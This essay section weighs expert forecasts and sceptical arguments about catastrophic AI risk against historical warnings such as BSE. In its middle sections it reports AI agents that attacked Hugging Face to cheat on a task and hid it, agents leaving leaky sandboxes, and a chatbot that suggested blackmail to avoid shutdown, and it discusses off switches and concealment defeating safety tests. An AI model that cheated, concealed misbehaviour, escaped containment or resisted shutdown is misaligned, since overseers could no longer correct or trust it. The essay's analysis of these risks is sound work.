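Asking for separate risk estimates under rapid and slower AI progress distinguishes disagreement about the danger from disagreement about the pace. Suppose two forecasters agree that a disaster has a 10% chance if AI progresses rapidly and a 1% chance if it does not. One thinks rapid progress has a 20% chance and the other 80%, so their overall estimates are 2.8% and 8.2%. If a survey asked only for the overall estimate, they would seem to disagree about how dangerous AI is, when they disagree only about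 how likely rapid progress is.

The panel's experts have underestimated the speed of AI progress at least once. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14% of the problems on a hard programming test in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, about five years earlier than the median expert had forecast, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one set of the problems. The test changes its problems over time, so later scores could be lower.

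Earlier forecasts erred in both directions. Between the 2016 survey and those of 2022 and 2023, researchers moved their predictions later for 15 of 18 specific tasks. So no simple correction would make researchers' forecasts accurate, though forecasts from the past few years have more often predicted advances too late than too early.

Opinion about slowing down may be changing too. In the 2023 survey, 35% of respondents said that slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 27% preferred the current speed and 39% wanted it faster. In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a new survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. That is much higher than the 35% in 2023, but a news report isn't enough to establish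 a shift, because surveying different researchers or mentioning catastrophe in the question could produce a gap of that size without anyone having changed their mind.

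## Applying the features to AI risk

Dismissals that were later reversed differed from those that were upheld in how experts handled the warning, so anyone can look for the same features in the case of AI risk before knowing how it ends. The AAAI panel's report is the fullest expert judgement from the years when outsiders did most of the warning.

In *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, Horvitz and Selman (2009) summarised the findings of a panel they had chaired. After several months of discussion and a meeting at Asilomar, its members doubted that there would be an intelligence explosion. They suggested telling people outside the field about the "low likelihood" of radical outcomes and explaining why scientists felt comfortable. The report gives no experiment or calculation to support the word "low". Some members thought that researchers still had to define an intelligence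 explosion properly, and Horvitz and Selman expected technical work to show how likely one was. The panel was therefore ready to reassure the public before anyone had done the work needed to justify it.

### Four reasons for dismissal

Since then, doubters have mostly relied on four reasons. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked 111 AI experts about three of them. Only about one in ten of the people Field emailed replied, so the survey's percentages are a rough guide.

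| Reason | Experts who agreed | How it stood in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI is too far away to worry about | 42% | Wrong about AI's abilities so far; open for AI that could take over |
| Future AI will be a tool without goals of its own | 37% | Failed as a reassurance; open as a claim about what AI is |
| People can always switch it off | 35% | Has held so far; untested on much more capable systems |
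| The worry distracts from present harms | Not asked | Failed for individuals; open for governments and funders |

### Too far away

This reason was a forecast that people could test only by waiting, and the first results are now in. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares predictions from 2022 with what happened. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. Superforecasters had given that a 2.3% chance and specialists 8.6%. The same people expected too much of green hydrogen and of machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air, so they were not simply pessimistic about technology.

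Later forecasts also lagged behind AI progress. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) reported that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics by 2040. The Riemann hypothesis, one of those problems, was proved with AI in November 2026. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. The median expert said one that takes a person 3.4 hours. A new model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed.

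But the same panel does not think human-level AI is close. Its median expert gave it an 80% chance of arriving before 2100 and, if it does come, expected it around 2050. By the panel's strict definition, human-level AI must beat nine in ten professionals at almost all desk work, at no more than five times the cost. So those who think an AI able to take over is decades away may still be right, even though the experts who once thought the same of today's systems were wrong. But most people now alive can expect to live to 2050, so that forecast is a poor reason to do nothing.

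### A tool that people can switch off

People who call AI a tool usually mean that it has no wishes of its own and will therefore do what its users want. The events of 2026 are evidence against the second claim. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face did so to cheat on a task they had been set, and concealed their misbehaviour. Pursuing the task was enough to lead to this behaviour, without any desire for power.

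Archer (2026), in *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue*, an essay written with Nobel Suhendra, gives the most thoughtful sceptical reading of these events. Archer, a philosopher who works at Microsoft, starts from chess engines, which pursue a fixed goal in a closed world and can never notice that a game is pointless. He argues that language models, unlike people who meet repeated obstacles, cannot step back and ask whether a plan makes sense, because they only extend the story their instructions began. He concludes that an AI that persists with a harmful plan is showing the limits of its general intelligence, and that an AI without those limits would see that the plan was absurd.

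Archer may be right about the incidents, and he accepts that AI still poses risks. But a system that carries out a bad plan skilfully without questioning it is close to what Bostrom feared. Archer's argument is reassuring only if nothing can become very capable in the real world without also learning to question its goals. There is reason to doubt that, because some human fanatics are good at planning and at dealing with people, yet spend years on aims that almost everyone else finds absurd.

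Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, worries more about people using AI to oppress and kill each other. That danger is serious, but it is different from AI escaping control, and evidence for one is not evidence against the other.

The off switch has a better record, since nothing in the public accounts of the 2026 incidents suggests that the companies could not stop their agents once they knew what was happening. The evidence that an off switch might fail comes mostly from experiments. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* mentions one in which an Anthropic chatbot suggested it could resort to blackmail to avoid being shut down. This shows that a model can behave as Good predicted in 1970 under the right conditions, but not how often that would happen in ordinary use or whether the blackmail would work.

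Somebody also has to be willing to switch the system off. The Council on Foreign Relations cites a projection that spending on AI could account for as much as 2.5% of American GDP in 2027. A company that found a worrying sign in its best model would be under great pressure to explain it away, just as the ministry was with BSE. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) examines a related argument, that there will be checkpoints at which people can intervene before a disaster. The incidents of 2026 were arguably such a checkpoint, so the response to them partly tests that argument.

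### A distraction from present harms

Researchers have tested only this one of the four reasons with a proper experiment. The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Some read headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, others about present problems such as discrimination, and others about AI's benefits. The University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* reports that the catastrophe headlines made people more afraid of catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms, which still worried them more than catastrophe did.

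Governments may behave differently from individual readers, because they have limited time and money. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, notes that the experiments leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulation. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) say the warnings already steer policy towards speculative threats, and cite a Californian bill that would have held companies responsible for catastrophic harm from future models. The governor rejected that bill, so it is a better example of what campaigners wanted than of what they achieved. Merve Hickok, who runs an AI policy non-profit, makes a more convincing complaint. She told The Philadelphia Inquirer that money on both sides has polarised the subject, and that policymakers now treat "AI safety" as something to embrace or resist when they should be dealing with civil rights.

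Whatever the answer, distraction is an argument about priorities. Like the shortage of respirators in 2020, it cannot show whether the danger is real.

### What the sceptics say now

The most careful sceptics no longer depend on any of these reasons. In April 2025, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out their alternative in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compared AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world without being a separate species. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. But they think people and organisations will change more slowly, and that this will set the pace of AI's effects. For example, AI may find new drugs very fast, but clinical trials take years. Other sceptics stop at that obstacle, while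 these three ask how trials could be made quicker and safer.

They also take seriously the idea that AI could automate AI research, but they doubt the evidence for it. Most tests use tasks whose success is easy to check, and AI has improved rapidly at those. On open-ended work they see a "growing chasm". When they had AI agents conduct research and write it up, expert reviewers rejected the papers. The major mathematical results of 2026 don't refute this, because a computer can check a proof line by line.

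Their view of safety follows from this. They expect powerful models to be widely available, so they think society has to be able to withstand attacks and accidents and recover from them. They call this resilience and consider it the most neglected defence. They don't think it is enough to make each model well behaved or to keep the best ones out of the wrong hands.

The main question is whether the obstacles would slow down an AI that was trying to get around them. Clinical trials delay a drug company because it obeys the law, but the agents that broke into outside systems did not wait for permission. Still, an AI that had broken into a computer system would be far from controlling power stations, factories and armies, and people would have many chances to notice along the way. There is almost no evidence about these later steps.

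Kapoor and his co-authors want more measurement and more defences, so they are not dismissing the warning. LeCun comes closer to dismissing it. He told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that he had no such worries, and he blames the incidents on leaky sandboxes, the closed environments in which companies test agents. Constantin (2026) summarises the interview in *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*. A leaky sandbox explains how the agents got out, but not why they then attacked what they found.

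In Seoul that October, LeCun said that AI mostly reproduces existing knowledge except in mathematics and software, and that it improves too gradually for a machine with superhuman powers to appear suddenly. Park (2026), in a report for the Korean news site iNews24, writes that he also said developing AI is safer than building jet aircraft, given proper safety standards. His point about gradual progress is reasonable, but the exception he allows is large, because AI research consists mainly of mathematics and software. Aircraft became safe partly because engineers could study each crash and fix the cause, which would be impossible after the accident that people like Hubinger fear.

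The machine-learning pioneer Michael I. Jordan told Cerf (2026), in *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, that superintelligence is a science-fiction term and that the people who warn about it are naive 25-year-olds, many of them not really engineers. That may describe some employees in Silicon Valley, but it doesn't describe Hinton, Bengio or Russell. Jordan also said that those who resign already have their stock options, but Coxon left before his shares vested. Jordan's stronger point is that a vague word can frighten people without helping them know what to look for.

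### What the early worriers knew

The people who gave most of the warnings in 2005 had no data that AI researchers lacked. Selman, the panel's co-chair, recalled in *Intelligence Explosion*, a set of slides from about 2014, that the warnings had come from outside AI and that the panel had found them too alarmist. The outsiders relied on Good's argument, which anyone could read, and were willing to take it seriously without knowing when it might apply. Richard Lacey similarly reasoned about BSE from public facts.

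The researchers' own experience may have misled them. Selman points out that the core ideas behind neural networks date from the mid-1980s but needed vastly more computing power and data to work. Many researchers had given up on them, and few predicted their success. The specialists had concluded from decades of disappointing results that progress was slow, but the results were disappointing because their computers were too small. Moravec had long argued that the field lacked the hardware it needed.

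One journalist who attacked worries about AI risk in 2015 has since written that he was wrong. He had assumed that if the danger were serious, computer scientists would be issuing joint statements and insurers would be preparing for a shock. He now thinks these institutions were poor at prediction or had little reason to try, and he gives much more weight to the people who warned early. As evidence, he cites two forecasters from their circle who, at the end of 2024, predicted AI progress in 2025 very accurately. Their main mistake was to underestimate how much AI companies would earn.

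The people who warned early about AI also made mistakes. In 1965, I. J. Good thought an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not exist before 2000. Much of the later theory assumed a machine that calculates a score for every action, whereas today's systems learned from human writing and can follow instructions in ordinary language. The warnings may also have started the AI race earlier, because they alarmed and fascinated the people who went on to found AI companies.

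Some prominent people who now warn about AI risk have made forecasts that turned out wrong. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists two as missed: Hinton's prediction that AI would replace radiologists and Amodei's prediction that it would write 90% of code by 2025. The site had settled only five forecasts, chosen because they were widely publicized, so it cannot show how often such people are wrong.

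Someone who was right about how fast AI would advance may still be wrong about its danger. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found no correlation between accuracy on short-term questions and views on threats to humanity's survival. The journalist can reasonably trust the early worriers more on what AI will be able to do next year, but he has much less reason to adopt their estimates of the risk of catastrophe.

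### Who is judging

The 2009 panel was partly meant to reassure people. Horvitz said at the time, in a story carried by Deccan Herald, that the field would sooner or later have to make some sort of statement because people were increasingly concerned. The published text also expressed more confidence than some of the people behind it had. David McAllester, who chaired the group that discussed control, later told a correspondent that many members supported the wording, but that he thought an AI chain reaction within a few decades should not be dismissed. He added that he was trying his hardest to cause one. The Southwood working party had also published a calmer sentence than some of its members would have used in private.

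By 2026 there were commercial reasons both to dismiss warnings about AI and to support them, sometimes within the same company. That April The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that OpenAI was among those backing political groups that attack "doomers" for holding back American progress. In September Altman supported a slowdown and said that safety concerns would delay OpenAI's sale of shares.

O'Sullivan (2025) argues in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* that the warnings serve AI companies. Leaders who say that superintelligence is inevitable and that only they can make it safe are asking for trust and power as well as caution. This is a good reason to distrust the remedies that companies propose, but it is little evidence of whether the danger is real, because a company would want to be in charge either way.

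Safety campaigners have money behind them too. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that wealthy donors have spent hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade to get elite institutions to take the risk seriously. Two of the largest donors, Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, were early investors in Anthropic. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI and criticises its safety practices, worries that many campaigners have become too friendly with the companies to propose anything that would hurt them. LeCun also has a financial stake, since he now runs a company, AMI Labs, and says the field needs a new kind of AI system.

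This feature could not separate good dismissals from bad ones in the six historical cases, and it cannot do so for AI risk either. Unusually, though, people with an interest in reassuring the public about AI are warning it instead. No minister warned in 1989 that British beef might kill people, and nobody in charge of CERN asked for the collider to be slowed down.

### Which way the evidence points

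The evidence for the warning has grown stronger in several ways since 2022. AI has improved faster than most forecasters expected, and models have behaved in ways that theorists had described, first in experiments and then in real systems. Many people close to the technology are alarmed.

These lines of evidence are less independent than they look. The insiders are alarmed partly because of the incidents and the rate of progress, so their testimony overlaps with some of that evidence. Researchers who had read the theory designed the experiments. The models learned from text that includes decades of fiction about rebellious machines, so a chatbot that resists being shut down may be continuing a familiar story, as Archer suggests. Its resistance would still matter if it could act on the story, but it would be weaker support for the theory that any advanced AI will try to preserve itself.

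How much the incidents should change someone's mind depends on how likely they thought such incidents would be if the warning were wrong. Suppose the incidents are 90% likely if AI is on course to escape control. A sceptic who expected companies to be careless might think them 60% likely even if the warning is wrong. The incidents then multiply the odds that the warning is right by 1.5, so a sceptic who started at 5% should move to about 7%. A sceptic who was sure that AI was an obedient tool might have thought them only 10% likely. That person should multiply the odds by nine and move from 5% to 32%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how informed people could read the same reports in 2026 and react so differently.

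*Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) divides the warning into three steps: an intelligence explosion, the superintelligence that results, and its lethal conflict with human interests. If each step has a 50% chance given the one before, the chance of all three is 12.5%. At 80% each it is 51%, and at 20% each it is less than 1%. People who disagree modestly about each step can therefore disagree enormously about the chance of extinction. The progress of 2026 is mainly evidence about the first step. The incidents are only weak evidence about the last, because the agents that caused them were far from superintelligent.

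The evidence on AI risk is moving in a similar direction to the evidence on BSE in the early 1990s, after the cat fell ill and before the first human cases. The evidence on MMR moved the other way, with each large study weakening the warning.

### Which specialists changed their minds

Selman dates the first shift to about 2014, when he saw sentiment change among a good fraction of AI researchers. He attributes it mainly to machines finally starting to see and hear. Hinton's change of mind in 2023 was also about how soon advanced AI would arrive. In both cases specialists learned something new about AI's abilities but little about whether people could control it. Arguments about control had existed since 1965, which suggests that many researchers had set them aside because advanced AI seemed so distant.

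Between mid-2025 and spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel raised its estimate of AI's importance by 2040 slightly, from 7.86 to 8.06 on a ten-point scale where electricity is 8 and agriculture is 9. About three-quarters of those who answered both times stayed within one point of their first answer.

The closest specialists are also hard to identify. Safety researchers study the question directly, and in Field's survey they strongly rejected the idea that people can always switch AI off. Their average agreement was 1.29 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 2.93 for academics. But the survey included only about ten safety researchers, most from a single fellowship programme, and people who doubt the danger seldom choose to work on it. The safety researchers also knew slightly less about difficult topics in machine learning than the other experts did.

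Company researchers have seen the strongest models, but they work among people who talk constantly about superintelligence. Of 25 specialists interviewed in 2025, 20 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. The academics interviewed were more sceptical of explosive growth than the specialists at companies, and it is unclear whether that is because they have seen less of the strongest models or are less caught up in the subject.

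The response to AI risk partly meets the definition of a reversal. Most AI researchers now want more safety research, and few serious sceptics still say the subject is a waste of time. But the field is divided on the most important claim, that AI could escape control and cause a catastrophe. In the cases of Cumbrian peat and surgery on newborns, the specialists had largely accepted the warnings by this stage.

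### Whether anything could settle it

No known measurement would settle the question before a catastrophe happened. Bareis and colleagues reviewed 81 academic papers on the subject and say such futures can't be proved or disproved, only judged more or less plausible. They found many bold claims with little support, and several papers in which the danger depended on AI becoming conscious. The stronger arguments, such as Omohundro's, don't need that assumption.

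Parts of the warning are testable, though. Kapoor and his co-authors plan to repeat their test of open-ended research with each generation of models. If reviewers began to accept the models' papers, one of the sceptics' best arguments would weaken. If the papers kept failing while scores on easily checked tasks rose sharply, an intelligence explosion would look less likely. This is the debate's closest equivalent to Anand's trial, because people who doubt the warning have said in advance what they will measure.

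Even a clear result might not bring agreement about AI, whereas in Cumbria everyone at least agreed what a reading of 1,500 becquerels meant. People disagree so much about how to interpret results on automated AI research that METR (2025), a group that tests what AI systems can do, asked eight experts on AI forecasting and ten superforecasters what various hypothetical results would mean for the future.

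The evidence may also be hard to see. Of the 25 specialists interviewed, 17 expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve their most capable research systems for internal use. If a model can conceal its misbehaviour, as OpenAI's agents did, a good result in a safety test is weaker evidence than it seems. A few years without visible harm would then be little reason for reassurance, just as the lack of human BSE cases was in 1990.

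Dated predictions will help a little. The next questions from the 2022 tournament come due in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom will have said by then that human-level AI exists. Superforecasters put the probability at 1% and specialists at 9%. Some of the most serious warnings also name years, but most describe only what AI *could* do by then. If Amodei's year passes without a swarm of agents taking over the internet, he can say that it was possible but people prevented it.

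### How AI risk differs from the six cases

In all six cases, somebody eventually examined something that already existed, such as contaminated lambs, patients, hormone levels or old stars. The harm had already happened, or researchers could run an experiment with tolerable consequences. Warnings about AI risk, by contrast, are forecasts about machines that nobody has built yet.

The Large Hadron Collider is the closest parallel, since the feared disaster there also lay in the future and would have left nobody to learn from it. But physicists could learn from cosmic rays, whereas nature has produced no superintelligent machines to study. People can learn little about much stronger AI from the safety of present AI, just as physicists could have learned little about the collider from low-energy cosmic rays. Ord and colleagues found that most of the danger in the physics case lay in the chance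 that the argument for safety was mistaken. Confident denials of AI risk have the same problem, and the argument behind them is much less exact than CERN's.

People can also change the outcome, whereas the Cumbrian farmers could not once the rain had fallen. If governments and companies slow down and build better safeguards, and no catastrophe follows, the warning may look like a false alarm even if it was right. If they do nothing and no catastrophe follows, that will be some evidence for the sceptics' view, but it could also be luck. Either way, the experts may never have a moment like Dorrell's statement of March 1996, when a minister had to tell Parliament that the reassurances had failed.

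The roles have also changed since 2005, when self-taught outsiders were warning a sceptical profession, as is usual in these cases. In 2026 those who warn include company heads, chief scientists, Hinton and Bengio, while LeCun is among the leading doubters. Neither side now consists of outsiders, so a general rule to trust experts, or to listen to the people they ignore, no longer favours either side.
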